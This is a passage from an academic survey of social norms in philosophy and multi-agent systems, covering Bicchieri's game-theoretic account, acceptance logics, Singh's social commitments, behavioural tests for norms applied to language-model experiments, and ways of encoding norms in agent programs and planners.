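The account's weak point as a reduction is its use of normative expectations. If the farmer believes that his neighbour thinks he *ought* to stay at home, the definition of a norm contains an "ought", though only inside a belief about somebody else's belief. Bicchieri's variant with punishment could remove it by mentioning only what others want and what they may do if they don't get it, but then the gang that demands protection money becomes a problem again. The account correctly excludes a shopkeeper who would pay regardless of what the other shopkeepers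 did, because he has no conditional preference. But shopkeepers who would all refuse if enough of the others refused seem to meet the conditions, at least in a street with plenty of gang members. If their payments are not a norm, the reason must be that nobody thinks the gang is entitled to the money, which brings an "ought" back into the definition.

### When cooperation becomes an equilibrium

Bicchieri also proposed a utility function that shows how a norm can change what people choose. In a simplified notation it is:

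U_i = π_i − k_i × L

Here π_i is what person i gets from the interaction itself, such as grass for her sheep. L is the largest loss that any violation causes to somebody other than the violator, compared with what that person would have had if the violator had conformed. If nobody violates the norm, L is zero. The non-negative number k_i represents how much i cares about the norm.

The farmers face a prisoner's dilemma. They get 3 each if both keep their sheep at home and 1 each if both trespass. If only one trespasses, the trespasser gets 4 and the other gets 0. When both follow self-interest, they both trespass and get 1 each instead of 3. The norm in this example is "keep your sheep at home if your neighbour does", which does not apply to a farmer whose neighbour trespasses.

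A lone trespasser reduces the neighbour's income from 3 to 0, so L is 3. If both farmers have a k of one half, the utilities of either one are:

| | The neighbour stays at home | The neighbour trespasses |
|---|---|---|
| Stay at home | 3 | 0 − 1.5 = −1.5 |
| Trespass | 4 − 1.5 = 2.5 | 1 |

The victim's utility falls below zero because L covers everyone's violations, and she minds her neighbour's as well as her own.

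Neither farmer now gains by trespassing if the other stays at home, so mutual cooperation is an equilibrium. In general this requires 3 ≥ 4 − 3k, so k must be at least one third for both farmers. This threshold is the trespasser's gain (1) divided by the victim's loss (3). The same ratio sets the threshold in any prisoner's dilemma with this norm, so the less a violator gains and the more the victim loses, the less people need to care about the norm for it to work. If either farmer's k is below one third, he trespasses whatever the other does, and the other does best to trespass too, however much he cares about the norm.

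Mutual trespass is still an equilibrium, since 1 is better than −1.5. The norm has turned the farmers' conflict into a coordination problem of the kind that Lewis studied, a result that Southwood and Eriksson also attribute to Bicchieri. The farmers' expectations determine which equilibrium they reach. With a k of one half, a farmer should stay at home only if she thinks the chance that her neighbour will stay at home is at least five in six. With a k of 1, two in three is enough. The threshold is always above one in two, so however much a farmer cares about the norm, she will trespass if she thinks her neighbour is more likely than not to trespass.

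Unlike a norm of this kind, the fine of 2 in the farmers' law works whatever a farmer expects the neighbour to do. If the fine is reliable, a farmer whose neighbour trespasses still does better by staying at home, earning 0 rather than −1.

The function takes the norm as given, so it is part of the causal claim rather than the definitional one. It also doesn't explain the value of k. A farmer may care about following the rule because she respects it or because she likes her neighbour.

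### What agents accept as members of an institution

Emiliano Lorini, Dominique Longin, Benoit Gaudou and Andreas Herzig built norms from acceptance instead. In *The logic of acceptance* (2009), they set out a logic for systems of agents that create, maintain and change their own institutions without an outside designer. Its basic formula is:

A_{I:x}(p)

The formula A_{I:x}(p) means that if the agents in the set I function together as members of the institution x, they accept p. When p is a contradiction, written ⊥, the formula means that they are not functioning together as members of x. To state that the agents actually accept p, one must therefore add ¬A_{I:x}(⊥).

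The institution matters because the same people may accept different things in different roles. Hakli and Negri (2011), in *Reasoning about collectively accepted group beliefs*, borrow an example from the philosopher Margaret Gilbert, in which a college's Food Committee and Library Committee have the same three members. The members accept, as the Food Committee, that people at the college have to eat too much starch, but they have no view on this as the Library Committee.

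Acceptance also differs from belief. A lawyer may accept in court that her client is innocent while privately believing that he is guilty. Herzig and Lorini (2009), in *Logics of individual and collective intentionality*, express the difference with two formulas:

B_i(B_i(p) → p)

B_i(A_{i:x}(p) → p)

The first, that agents believe that whatever they believe is true, is a theorem of the usual logic of belief. The second is that agents believe that whatever they accept is true. Herzig and Lorini reject it as a general principle because it would force the lawyer to believe in her client's innocence.

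A group, like the lawyer, can accept something without believing it. Herzig and Lorini repeat the philosopher Raimo Tuomela's example of the Communist Party of Ruritania, which at the end of the 1980s accepted that capitalist countries would soon perish, although none of its members believed it. Common belief could not represent this, because a group commonly believes something only if every member believes it.

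The group's acceptance is not a simple count of its members' opinions either. Herzig and Lorini illustrate this with a puzzle from the philosopher Philip Pettit. Three judges agree to admit a student to a doctoral programme if and only if he is good at both mathematics and English, and they decide each question by majority vote.

| | Good at mathematics? | Good at English? | Admit? |
|---|---|---|---|
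| Judge 1 | yes | yes | yes |
| Judge 2 | yes | no | no |
| Judge 3 | no | yes | no |
| Majority | yes | yes | no |

Each judge is consistent, but a majority finds the student good at each subject and a majority refuses to admit him. A group that accepted the rule and every majority verdict would accept a contradiction, which in this logic means it no longer functions as a group. Majority voting therefore cannot safely define what groups accept, though an institution can still use it as its procedure.

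Lorini and his co-authors go further and treat collective acceptance as irreducible to individual attitudes. Their formal semantics specifies the worlds compatible with what a group accepts separately for each set of agents and each institution. Some axioms connect these sets of worlds. For example, if a group functions together and accepts p, so does every smaller set of its members. But the logic gives no formula for computing a group's acceptance from what its members believe and want. It is therefore less useful than Bicchieri's account for reducing norms to the beliefs and goals of individual agents.

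### From acceptance to obligation

Lorini's principle linking acceptance to institutions has two cases. In an informal institution, such as a language, something is true if and only if the members collectively accept it. A word has its meaning because the language's speakers accept that it does. In a formal institution, the legislators' acceptance determines what is true. The legal drinking age in France is 18 because the French legal authority accepts that it is, even if drinkers do not.

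The difference matters to the third farmer, who moved to the valley after her neighbours had agreed on a law against trespass. Herzig and Lorini assume that acceptances are public within a group, meaning that if its members accept something, each of them believes that they do, and if they don't, each believes that they don't. They treat this as an axiom about the members themselves rather than deriving it from attitudes attributed to a normative agent. So as long as the newcomer has not heard of the law, no group that includes her can accept it. Hakli and Negri observe that an agreement need not survive when a group grows, so a law accepted by two farmers is not automatically accepted by the group of three. If the valley is an informal institution, she has to accept the law together with the others before it holds among all three. If it is a formal one with the first two as legislators, the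 law can hold without her knowledge.

A constitutive norm now has a simple form. That a fence counts as property in the valley means roughly that the valley's members accept "if there is a fence, there is property". For an obligation, the natural step is to reuse Anderson's constant V, for "a violation has occurred", and put acceptance where Anderson had necessity:

O_x(p) = A_{I:x}(¬p → V)

The valley's farmers have an obligation to keep their sheep at home if, as members of the valley, they accept that failing to do so implies a violation. Anderson left open which situations his box should range over. Here it ranges over those compatible with what the members accept, so the obligation ends if the farmers stop accepting the law.

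V still means "violation", so what the farmers accept is a normative claim. This circularity is less of a problem here than it was for Conte and Castelfranchi's normative beliefs, which needed something else to make them true. In an informal institution, the members' acceptance that crossing is a violation makes it one, much as people's acceptance of banknotes makes them money. The theory explains what it takes for a norm to exist, but a designer who wants to build agents like the farmers from beliefs and goals also needs to know what the farmers are thinking when they consider something a violation, which the theory does not explain.

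### Norms that people break and norms that people would like to break

Southwood and Eriksson also hold that a norm exists in a group when its members accept a principle, but they mean a more sincere acceptance than the lawyer's. They follow Hart, who observed that chess players not only move the queen in the same way but also regard the move as a standard, criticise players who depart from it and admit that such criticism of themselves is fair. For Southwood and Eriksson, a principle is a norm of a group if a significant proportion of the members have this attitude to it and everyone knows that they do. From this they argue that norms, unlike conventions, do not depend on what people do or want.

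To argue that norms do not depend on behaviour, Southwood and Eriksson imagine a Moldova where people agree that nobody should urinate in public swimming pools. They disapprove of anyone they catch and feel guilty when they do it themselves, yet most of them do it. A convention that most people ignored would no longer be a convention, but the Moldovans still seem to have a norm. Southwood and Eriksson reject the objection that the real norm is to disapprove of people who urinate in pools, which the Moldovans do follow. They answer that the Moldovans object mainly to the urinating, and that if they also object to somebody who refuses to condemn it, they do so only because they object to the act itself.

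A better reply is that social norms, unlike moral ones, are connected to custom. An Oxford don thinks that one must pass the port to the left partly because that is what dons do. Southwood and Eriksson agree, but argue that the don need only *believe* that other dons do it. The Moldovans can believe that most people refrain, since offences in a swimming pool are hard to see. In *Rules, Reasons, and Acceptance*, Perry (2012) likewise prefers an acceptance theory to Hart's view that a rule requires an actual practice as well as an attitude.

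One argument that norms don't depend on desires uses the example of a beach in Australia. Suppose every Australian secretly longs for everyone to go naked there. The norm against nudity still exists as long as they think they must not go naked and disapprove of those who do. Some philosophers hold that nobody can sincerely accept a principle without being motivated to follow it. Southwood and Eriksson reply that this is plausible only if the motive can be weak, and the bathers may well have a wish to cover up that is weaker than their wish to go naked.

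These examples are a weaker objection to Bicchieri's account than to Lewis's. Her norms can exist while nobody follows them, so widespread violation is not in itself a counterexample. The Moldovans are still a difficulty, though. They believe that others refrain from urinating and would disapprove of it, but they urinate anyway. They therefore lack the conditional preference that Bicchieri requires, so on her account they have no social norm.

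The beach example is harder to judge because the two sides use "prefer" differently. If a person's preference is whatever he chooses after weighing everything, then a bather who keeps his trunks on because he worries about the neighbours prefers, all things considered, to keep them on. He satisfies Bicchieri's condition, however much he would enjoy taking them off. Southwood and Eriksson foresee this reply and insist that a person might still prefer to break the norm after taking the disapproval into account. That is surely possible, but if nearly all the bathers were like that, we would expect many of them to be naked, and the example would be like the swimming pool one again.

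The remaining disagreement is about what norms are for. Southwood and Eriksson think that norms serve to make people accountable, by giving them a recognised right to demand things of one another. They argue by analogy that a parent who commands a child to do only what the child was going to do or wanted to do anyway cannot hold the child to account. A norm that vanished whenever people stopped wanting to follow it could not make them accountable either. A theorist who mainly wants to predict behaviour has less reason to count the Moldovans' rule as a norm, since knowing about it does not help much in predicting what happens in the pool.

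### A rule that nobody in the office likes

Suppose everyone in an office stays until seven, although the work is finished by five and they would all rather go home. Whether staying late is a norm in this office depends on the theory of norms and on what kind of dislike the workers have for staying.

| What the staff privately think | Bicchieri | Southwood and Eriksson | Logic of acceptance |
|---|---|---|---|
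| "I must stay, but I hate it." | norm, if others' expectations outweigh the wish to leave | norm | norm, if they accept it as staff |
| "The rule is silly, but the others believe in it." | norm, on the same condition | no norm | norm, if they accept it as staff |
| "The rule is silly, and we all know that we all think so." | no norm, unless they still expect to face demands or punishment | no norm | norm, if they accept it as staff |

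In the second row, everyone is mistaken about everyone else. Bicchieri's conditions allow for this, because they concern what people believe about others, whether or not those beliefs are true. The utility function, however, covers only norms whose violation makes someone worse off. Nobody suffers when a colleague leaves at five, and some would be relieved to see it, so L is zero and the size of k makes no difference. To explain why the staff stay, the payoffs must include the disapproval they expect from colleagues as a sanction. If an early evening is worth 2 to each of them and the expected disapproval lowers their payoff by 3, they stay. If an anonymous survey then shows that nobody minds, they no longer expect disapproval and should all leave at five.

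Southwood and Eriksson's theory has the opposite problem. It easily handles the first row, where people sincerely accept a rule they find onerous. In the second row nobody accepts the principle, so the theory implies that there is no norm, only a shared illusion of one. Southwood and Eriksson can defend this verdict, since the survey would show the staff that they had been wrong about something, presumably about whether the office had a norm. But before the survey, the staff watch the clock and frown at early leavers just as they would if the norm were real. *Against acceptance theories of social norms* (2025) denies that a norm must be generally accepted, but notes that those who defend this requirement are making a conceptual claim about what counts as a social norm. Its defenders can therefore agree with Bicchieri about everything that happens in the office and disagree only about whether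 to call it a norm.

The logic of acceptance does best on the third row. Herzig and Lorini describe two children, from a study by the psychologist Jean Piaget, who play at riding a broom. As players, they accept both that the broom is a horse and that neither of them believes it. The staff could treat the seven o'clock rule in the same way, as the Ruritanian party treats its doctrine. Publishing a survey need not change anything, because the logic does not require acceptance to follow private opinion. But the logic does not explain why the staff go home at seven. Acceptance has no connection to their goals, so an agent that accepted the rule as a member of staff would still need some reason to act on it.

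It is also unclear how the staff could get rid of the rule. *On the dynamics of institutional agreements* (Herzig, de Lima and Lorini, 2009) adds public announcements to the logic. When something is announced within an institution, the situations in which it is false are removed from those compatible with what the members accept. This works well for adding rules. But if the staff accept that leaving at five is a violation and somebody announces to them, as staff, that they may leave at five without violating anything, no situations are left. In the logic, this means that they have stopped functioning as members of the office. Modelling an office that drops a rule and keeps functioning requires another operation, one that lets members accept less than they did before.

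## Norms as public facts outside any agent's mind

An anonymous survey can show whether office staff privately accept a rule, but nobody can survey an online market in which the buyers and sellers are programs belonging to rival firms. The firms keep their code secret, and even someone who could read it might find nothing that clearly corresponds to a belief or a goal. The computer scientist Munindar Singh concludes that what such agents owe one another has to depend on their public interactions.

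### Why nobody can check a belief

Singh developed this argument as a criticism of agent communication languages, the standard sets of messages that programs by different designers use to communicate. The early languages defined each message by the sender's state of mind. In the standard issued by FIPA, a body that sets standards for agent software, an agent may inform another that it is raining only if it believes it is raining. Such a rule is of little use as a standard if nobody can tell whether an agent has broken it. Singh argues in *Commitments in multiagent systems* that nobody can, because claims about an agent's beliefs and intentions are indefensible when agents differ in design and their internal states are private.

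Many of Singh's colleagues came to agree with him. In *Research Directions in Agent Communication* (2013), Chopra, Artikis and seven colleagues disagree about a good deal, but all nine accept that the meaning of messages in open systems must rest on social rather than mental notions. Two of them, Andrew Jones and Alexander Artikis, doubt that Singh's own notion, the social commitment, is enough by itself.

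### A commitment from offer to delivery

A social commitment is something that one agent owes another, unlike the private commitment to a plan that turns a goal into an intention. Singh (1999), in *An ontology for commitments in multiagent systems*, gives it four parts: a debtor, a creditor, a group that provides the context, and whatever the debtor has to bring about. His later version also includes a condition. If Bianca offers to send Alessia a camera for $200, the commitment is:

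C(Bianca, Alessia, Alessia pays $200, Bianca sends the camera)

Bianca is the debtor and Alessia the creditor. The payment is the condition, and sending the camera is the content. The context is the marketplace where they trade, which can settle disputes and penalise sellers.

| Event | State of the commitment |
|---|---|
| Bianca makes the offer | active, but conditional on payment |
| Alessia pays | detached: Bianca now owes the camera unconditionally |
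| Bianca sends the camera | discharged |
| Alessia has paid, and Bianca fails to send it | violated |

Alessia can also release Bianca from the commitment or assign her claim to a friend, and Bianca can delegate the delivery to another seller. Bianca can cancel too, but the marketplace may then penalise her. Singh would expect the marketplace to excuse a merchant whose factory was destroyed by a tsunami, but not one who had found a buyer willing to pay more.

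None of these steps depends on what either woman thinks. Bianca may have made the offer only to stop Alessia from buying elsewhere, and Alessia may suspect this. If Alessia pays and no camera arrives, she can still complain.

Singh's best-known example of a commitment without a matching goal is an airline that sells 120 tickets for a plane with 100 seats. It has a commitment to every passenger, but it can't have the goal of boarding all of them. It need not be deceiving anyone, since it may have good evidence that at least 20 people will miss the flight. The example depends on what the airline promises. If it promises only to carry or compensate each passenger, it can easily have the goal of keeping all 120 promises. On Singh's reading, it promises each passenger a seat and pays compensation if it breaks that promise.

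Some theorists had hoped to link separate minds through mutual belief, which has the same endless levels as the common knowledge in Lewis's definition of a convention. Singh objects that mutual belief is far too fragile. If Alessia doubted a belief at the hundredth level, the mutual belief would be gone, but Bianca would still owe her a camera. Mutual belief also can't be created by messages that may take any length of time to arrive. Bianca can't be sure that her offer has reached Alessia, Alessia can't be sure that her acknowledgement has reached Bianca, and the sender of each further message has the same doubt. Singh considers himself bound as soon as he posts a letter offering a student a research post, before she knows anything about it. If the letter is lost, he may escape the obligation, but only because nobody can produce the letter.

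The same delays cause problems for public records. Suppose Alessia's payment crosses with a message from Bianca withdrawing the offer. Alessia will conclude that Bianca owes her a camera, and Bianca will conclude that she doesn't. Chopra points out that such a system has no overall state to consult, only what each agent has observed, and he and Singh have worked on rules for commitments that keep the two sides from drawing different conclusions. A commitment is therefore public in the sense that an arbitrator can examine the messages that are evidence for it, though the parties may still disagree about it in the meantime.

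### Threats, laws and conventions

Castelfranchi agrees with Singh that social commitments do not reduce to individuals' attitudes, but he wants to connect them more closely to those attitudes. He would require the creditor to accept a commitment before it exists, since otherwise a threat to harm somebody would count as a commitment to them. Singh accepts this consequence. He replies that somebody can harm a victim without the victim's acceptance, and that requiring acceptance leaves no way to describe the period between an offer and its answer. If Bianca makes Alessia an offer, Bianca is bound even before Alessia answers, because Alessia can take up the offer whenever she likes.

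Singh's account can distinguish a gang's demand from an obligation without having to explain legitimacy, an advantage he does not mention. When a gang threatens to smash the windows of shopkeepers who don't pay, the gang is the debtor of the resulting commitment. The shopkeepers have promised nothing, so they have no commitment to pay. It is less clear whether a frightened shopkeeper who says "I'll pay on Friday" is committed to paying. The city would presumably refuse to enforce the promise, but the gang has its own rules, so the answer depends on which group provides the context.

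To get from commitments to norms, Singh lets the group itself be a creditor. What an agent ought to do is what it has committed to the group to do, without the power to cancel. The delivery robot's obligation to wait at red lights becomes:

C(robot, city, city, the robot waits)

Here the city is both the creditor and the context. Singh also counts a society's metacommitments, which are commitments about commitments, as its norms. For example, if members of a society must always answer messages, each message an agent receives creates a new commitment to reply. An agent may also have a personal policy of the same form, such as doing whatever anybody asks, but the policy is not a norm if the agent doesn't owe it to anyone.

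This is a reduction too, but it replaces one normative notion with another. Singh does not formally define commitment, and saying that Bianca has a commitment already means that she owes something. His account also suits contracts better than laws. According to his later essay, commitments arise from the debtor's own communications, whereas an authority can impose obligations by fiat. The farmer who moved to the valley after her neighbours had made their law against trespass has communicated nothing. The 1999 version can cover her, because in that version agents acquire commitments by joining a group or taking on a role, but someone then has to decide whether moving to the valley counts as joining.

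Conventions raise a harder problem. A share price quote reports the last known price, while a shop's price quote is an offer to sell, and only convention makes them different. Singh suggests that a convention consists of the participants' commitments to it. But if messages also create those commitments, the messages need an earlier convention to give them meaning, and so on without end. He could stop the regress with what he calls implicit commitments, such as not pushing into a queue at a bus stop. Agents have these simply by belonging to a group and need not represent them. But implicit commitments correspond to habits of interaction, and something has to distinguish them from mere habits. The obvious candidate is an attitude of the people in the queue, who think pushing in is wrong.

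### Keeping score of claims

Rodger Kibble, in a paper in AISB's *Proceedings of the Symposium on Normative Multi-Agent Systems* (2005), follows the philosopher Robert Brandom in treating assertions as public commitments. Anyone who asserts something undertakes to defend it if challenged. If the defence succeeds, or nobody challenges the claim, others normally treat the speaker as entitled to it. Suppose someone says that all Quakers are pacifists, that all Republicans are warmongers, and that Richard Nixon was both a Quaker and a Republican. The speaker is committed to two incompatible claims about Nixon but cannot be entitled to both.

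Kibble finds Singh's treatment of assertion incomplete. For Singh, an agent that informs another of something commits itself to the truth of what it says, but it is not obvious what the agent must do to honour that commitment. Kibble's answer is that the agent must defend the claim when challenged, which other agents can check. In Kibble's account, each agent also keeps its own score of what every speaker has acknowledged, what else follows from it, and which claims the speaker is entitled to make. Because there is no single official record, two honest scorekeepers can disagree.

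### Beliefs and goals that belong to a role

Boella, Hulstijn and van der Torre (2005), in *A Synthesis Between Mental Attitudes and Social Commitments in Agent Communication Languages*, attribute beliefs and goals to roles as well as to agents. They treat a dialogue as a game whose roles have public beliefs and goals, and constitutive norms determine how each move changes them. If Bianca, who is selling a camera, writes that it works, her message counts as giving the seller's role the belief that it works. Whoever plays the seller must then act as if she believed it, and must keep the role's attitudes coherent just as she would her own. If Bianca then tells Alessia that the shutter has never opened, she has played the role badly, whatever she privately thinks.

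This concedes something to each side. Those who define messages by mental attitudes can keep their vocabulary and, as Boella, Damiano and colleagues point out in *A Common Ontology of Agent Communication Languages*, the logics and software developed for FIPA's standard. But they give up the idea that the attitudes in the definition are the ones that drive the agent's behavior. The seller's belief may have no influence on Bianca. Singh's side gets attitudes that anyone can check against a transcript, but has to admit that public beliefs and goals can serve many of the purposes for which he uses commitments.

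Attributing beliefs to a role does not explain the duty to play the role properly. "Must act as if" is itself an obligation, and it falls on Bianca, not on the seller she plays. Boella and van der Torre could restate this obligation as a goal of the normative agent that runs the game, and Singh could call it a commitment to the other players.

### Norms as patterns that a group maintains

A commitment can be on the public record even if nobody ever honours commitments of that kind. *In Search of Machine Normativity* (Anagnou and Salge, 2026) instead looks for norms in what groups actually do. Anagnou and Salge worry that most definitions presuppose human abilities, such as reasoning about other people's beliefs. A researcher who searched for those abilities in language models would miss any norms that arose among the models by other means. Anagnou and Salge therefore adapt a psychologically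 neutral definition that Westra and colleagues had proposed for animals.

On their definition, a norm is a regularity in a group's behaviour that the members' reactions to conformity and nonconformity keep going, and that is only one of several on which similar groups could settle. For reactions to have this effect, the members must be able to influence one another, each must have something at stake, and the others must be able to improve or worsen it. An agent has a stake in something if it changes its behaviour when that thing is under threat. There are three tests:

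1. Does the behaviour become more uniform across the group? If not, there is no regularity to explain.
2. Does the regularity disappear when the members can no longer reward or punish one another? If it does, their reactions were maintaining it. If it persists, it still passes as long as such reactions maintained it earlier in the same community, as with norms that people have internalised.
3. Do groups that start under similar conditions settle on different behaviours?

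Animals that all drink at the only water hole in a dry landscape fail the second test, because the landscape explains their behaviour. High-frequency traders fail the third. The pressure on them is social, since each firm's speed costs its rivals money, but it pushes every such market towards the highest speed that technology allows. Anagnou and Salge call this social scaffolding. Between Chicago and New York, a new cable cut the round-trip time from 16 milliseconds to 13, and microwave links soon cut it to 8.5. Sharecropping looks more like a norm. In a survey of more than 300 Indian villages, nearly everyone within a village divided the crop on the same terms, but the terms differed between villages with similar soil and rainfall.

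Some surprising things count as norms under this definition. Calvano and colleagues let pricing algorithms compete in a simulated market, where they learned to keep prices high and to punish price cuts with temporary price wars. The prices they reached varied across 1,000 runs. This pattern appears to meet all three tests for a norm, although no algorithm needs to represent undercutting as wrong. Paying protection money also seems to meet them, if the gang belongs to the same community as the shopkeepers and the going rate varies from street to street.

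It also excludes some apparent norms. The Moldovans who condemn urinating in swimming pools mostly do it themselves, so they don't regularly abstain and their rule fails the first test. If every human group, wherever it started, ended up forbidding its members to kill one another, that rule would fail the third test, though most people would still call it an important norm. The third test fits arbitrary customs such as driving on the left, but it is doubtful that all norms are arbitrary in this way.

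### Two experiments with language models

Anagnou and Salge apply their definition to other researchers' published experiments. In one, Zhu and colleagues adapted Solomon Asch's studies of conformity, in which people often went along with a group's plainly wrong answer. Zhu and colleagues chose questions that a language model answered correctly on its own, then showed it a discussion in which every other participant gave the same wrong answer. The model often switched to the majority's answer.

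The model's behaviour shifts towards the group, which satisfies the first part of the definition, but nothing in the experiment maintains it. The other participants are only lines of text, which cannot react to the model or be affected by it. Anagnou and Salge conclude that the model emulates a regularity that human communities once maintained and that it learned from their writing. The model may still act as if something were at stake. In a study by Bito and colleagues, five of the six models tested conformed more when their vote would carry their name or count in a performance review. If the same models could really reward and punish one another for disagreeing, a norm might form, but the experiment does not test this.

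The other case is a naming game by Ashery and colleagues. In each round, two agents from a population of 24 each choose one of ten names. Both gain 100 points if the names match and lose 50 if they don't. Each agent sees only its own last five interactions, and nobody tells it that it belongs to a population. The populations still converge on a shared name. Anagnou and Salge count the result as a norm because the agents can raise or lower one another's scores and different runs end with different names. The result passes the third test only weakly, because the populations favour certain names, even where individual agents show no such bias. The experimenters told the agents to maximise their points, so the game shows that language models can sustain a norm when given a stake. It doesn't show which stakes they would have otherwise.

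In a follow-up, Flint and colleagues found that the verdict can depend on population size. They offered two words instead of ten names, and studied large populations by simulating agents that chose words with probabilities taken from the models. Above a certain size, every population that reached agreement settled on the same word. This threshold ranged from two agents to around ten thousand, depending on the model and the words. Above it, the third test fails and the convention is social scaffolding.

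It is odd for a norm to stop being a norm because more agents have joined. A member of the larger population earns the same points and faces the same penalties for a mismatch as before, so it has the same reason to use the word that the others use. The difference in size matters when asking whether the group could have turned out otherwise, but much less when asking what the agent is responding to.

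### Why an agent acts on the record

The mentalist has that second interest. Castelfranchi holds that social phenomena result from behaviour, and behaviour from the mental mechanisms that control it, so a theory without those mechanisms cannot explain how a norm has any effect. Bianca may fear a penalty or think that she should keep her word, and the commitment looks the same either way, just as the robots stop at the same red light for different reasons.

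Castelfranchi also argues that public behaviour can match what someone claims without honouring the claim. Suppose a pregnant woman on a bus thinks she has a right to a certain seat, and the man sitting there gets up because he has reached his stop. She gets the seat, but he has not acknowledged her right to it. If he gives it up out of pity, he hasn't acknowledged it either, and she owes him gratitude that she would not owe if he had recognised her claim.

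Singh expects an intelligent agent to represent its commitments and reason about them, and he expects its commitments and goals to influence each other, but he doesn't define commitments in terms of goals. When a reliable friend promises him a lift to the airport and doesn't turn up, Singh can tell at once that the friend has broken the promise. He may learn later that the friend forgot or had an emergency, which bears on whether to forgive him. If the existence of the promise depended on the friend's beliefs and intentions, Singh would have to find those out before he could say that anything had gone wrong.

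This is a good argument against the definitional claim, at least for the private attitudes of the agent who owes something. It does not address the causal claim, which concerns how agents come to act. Anagnou and Salge allow for that question by making the search for a mechanism a separate step, after the tests have found a norm. But Chopra observes that researchers on commitments have mostly specified the rules of interaction and paid little attention to how an agent should decide when to make a commitment or whether it can keep one. A seller program with a perfect record of its commitments still needs some goal or rule that makes it send the camera once Alessia has paid.

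## Norms translated into constraints, costs and plans

Engineers can give the seller program such a goal or rule without settling what Bianca's commitment is. The translation claim is only that someone has to put the commitment into a form the program's decision procedure can use. A scheduler works with tasks, deadlines and priorities, a planner with goals and costs, and a learning program with numerical feedback. None of these has an obvious place for every part of a norm.

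### Obligations in the agent's timetable

*Programming Norm-Aware Agents* (Alechina, Dastani and Logan, 2012) describes N-2APL, a programming language for BDI agents that must choose between their own goals and an organisation's norms. When a norm applies to an agent, the organisation sends it a message. For an obligation, the message contains the state to bring about, a deadline and a sanction. The agent adds the state to its goals, attaches the deadline, and ranks the new goal by how important it is to avoid the sanction. The agent keeps prohibitions on a separate list rather than adding them to its goals. It also ranks them by their sanctions, and compares them with the expected effects of each plan.

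To decide what to do and when, the agent goes through its possible plans, starting with those that serve the most important goals:

1. It drops a plan that would break a prohibition ranked higher than the plan.
2. If the plan can run alongside others, the agent keeps it as long as it can finish by its deadline.
3. If the plan needs the agent's undivided attention, the agent tries to fit it among the other plans of that kind, earliest deadline first. It keeps the plan only if all of them still meet their deadlines.

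Alechina and colleagues use the example of an agent that has agreed to review papers and then has a family emergency. Suppose that at nine in the morning the agent has three tasks that each need undivided attention. In order of importance, they are the emergency (three hours, by noon), a review for a major conference (four hours, by five o'clock) and a review for a workshop (three hours, by three o'clock). The agent schedules the emergency until noon and the conference review until four. To meet its deadline, the workshop review would have to come before the conference review, which would then last until seven. The agent therefore drops the workshop review and accepts the damage to its reputation. Getting a student to write it would take the agent only half an hour, but the workshop forbids reviewers to show papers to anyone. If the sanction for showing the paper ranks above the sanction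 for a late review, the agent drops this plan too.

The ranking has no quantities, so one important goal outweighs any number of lesser ones. Even then, finding the best set of plans is NP-complete, so Alechina and colleagues settle for a weaker standard that the agent can meet quickly. Under this standard, the agent may carry out one task when it could have carried out two others, each as important as the first. They also give prohibitions no deadlines, because they prove that doing so would make the agent's scheduling intractable. A designer therefore can't ban noisy deliveries only until eight in the morning.

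Alechina and colleagues state that the agent is motivated by avoiding sanctions, not by fulfilling obligations. It resembles the person who stops at a red light to avoid a fine, although a designer can make it "social", as in BOID, by ranking all its obligations above its own goals.

### Norms that arrive after the program is written

An N-2APL agent can receive new obligations while running, but it can fulfil them only if its programmer has supplied suitable plans. In *A Semantic Framework for Socially Adaptive Agents*, Van Riemsdijk, Dennis and colleagues (2015) repeat a broader objection from their earlier work, that adding newly adopted norms to an agent as further beliefs, goals or rules is not enough, because it will be difficult, and perhaps impossible, to make the agent comply this way. The programmer does not know which combinations of norms the agent will meet, and the norms may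 have to change both how it pursues its goals and how it reacts to events.

Suppose a hospital tells a delivery robot to be silent on the wards at night. If the robot stores this as a belief, nothing changes unless its program uses that belief. If it adopts silence as a goal, it may plan quieter routes, but an old rule may still make it greet anyone who opens a door. A new rule against greeting people would conflict with the old one, and the program might have no way to choose between them. This objection is weaker against N-2APL, which also checks plans against prohibitions, than against a design that adds the norm and changes nothing else.

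One remedy is to edit the agent's plans. *What if Pinocchio Were a Reinforcement Learning Agent* (Alcaraz, 2026) describes a method by Meneguzzi and Luck for doing this. When the agent accepts a norm, it searches its plan library, removes plans that would violate a prohibition and generates new ones to fulfil an obligation. Van Riemsdijk and colleagues instead leave the agent's program alone and change the mechanism that executes it. They write norms in linear temporal logic, which describes sequences of states using terms such as "always" and "next". For example, a rescue robot that enters a room must send a message to the other robots before it leaves. The translation turns this norm into rules that the mechanism can check one step at a time. Until the robot sends the message, it counts as waiting and must not leave. At the next step, it must either send the message or still be waiting.

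At each step, the mechanism works as follows:

1. If the agent's own program offers an action that satisfies all the norms, the agent takes it.
2. Otherwise, the agent takes any other possible action that satisfies them, which may be simply to wait.
3. If there is no such action, the agent stops.

Prohibitions thus filter the program's choices, and obligations can insert actions that the program would never have chosen. The third step is less satisfactory. In another of the paper's examples, a care robot must immediately leave a patient's room when the family arrives and hold a device when the doctor asks. If both happen at once, the robot stops. It has taken no forbidden action, which van Riemsdijk and colleagues call weak compliance, but the family and the doctor would both say it had broken a norm. Strong compliance requires that the agent never has to stop this way. The researchers prove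 that an agent achieves it exactly when it never reaches a state in which the norms require something impossible, require two actions at once, or require and forbid the same action. If the norms only forbid actions, any agent can comply strongly, because it can always wait.

The mechanism looks only one step ahead, so the robot may end up in a conflict it could have avoided. The version in the paper also leaves out norms that require something to happen eventually, so the rescue robot could stay in the room forever without sending its message and still comply.

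### Plans with a price

An agent that plans can look further ahead. Panagiotidi and colleagues also use temporal logic, but as an intermediate step in translating deontic statements into a planning problem. For example, an obligation to return a borrowed device before the end of a shift becomes a condition on sequences of states, and a planner can compare sequences by whether they meet it. Van Riemsdijk and colleagues object that planning assumes a finite horizon, and that designers do not always want to model an agent as a planner.

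Meneguzzi and colleagues keep the BDI agent's library of plans and have the agent rank the plans by the norms each would violate. Tummala and Inclezan (2025) point out in *Autonomous Agents and Policy Compliance* that somebody must first generate the plans for such an agent. Their agent builds its own. The designer writes the norms in a policy language and gives each prohibition or obligation a penalty, initially of one to three points. A translator turns the policy into a logic program, and a solver searches for the best plan. The agent may violate any norm, including one the policy calls strict, because "strict" only means that the norm has no exceptions. The program also records which norm the agent violated at which step, so each penalty remains tied to a norm even though the planner treats it as a cost.

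In their main example, a self-driving car travels between fourteen locations in a small town. In ordinary mode it minimises penalties first and then time, and in emergency mode it does the reverse. On one journey the two modes produce these plans:

| Mode | Steps | Penalty points | Units of time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 6 | 0 | 67 |
| Emergency | 4 | 15 | 30 |

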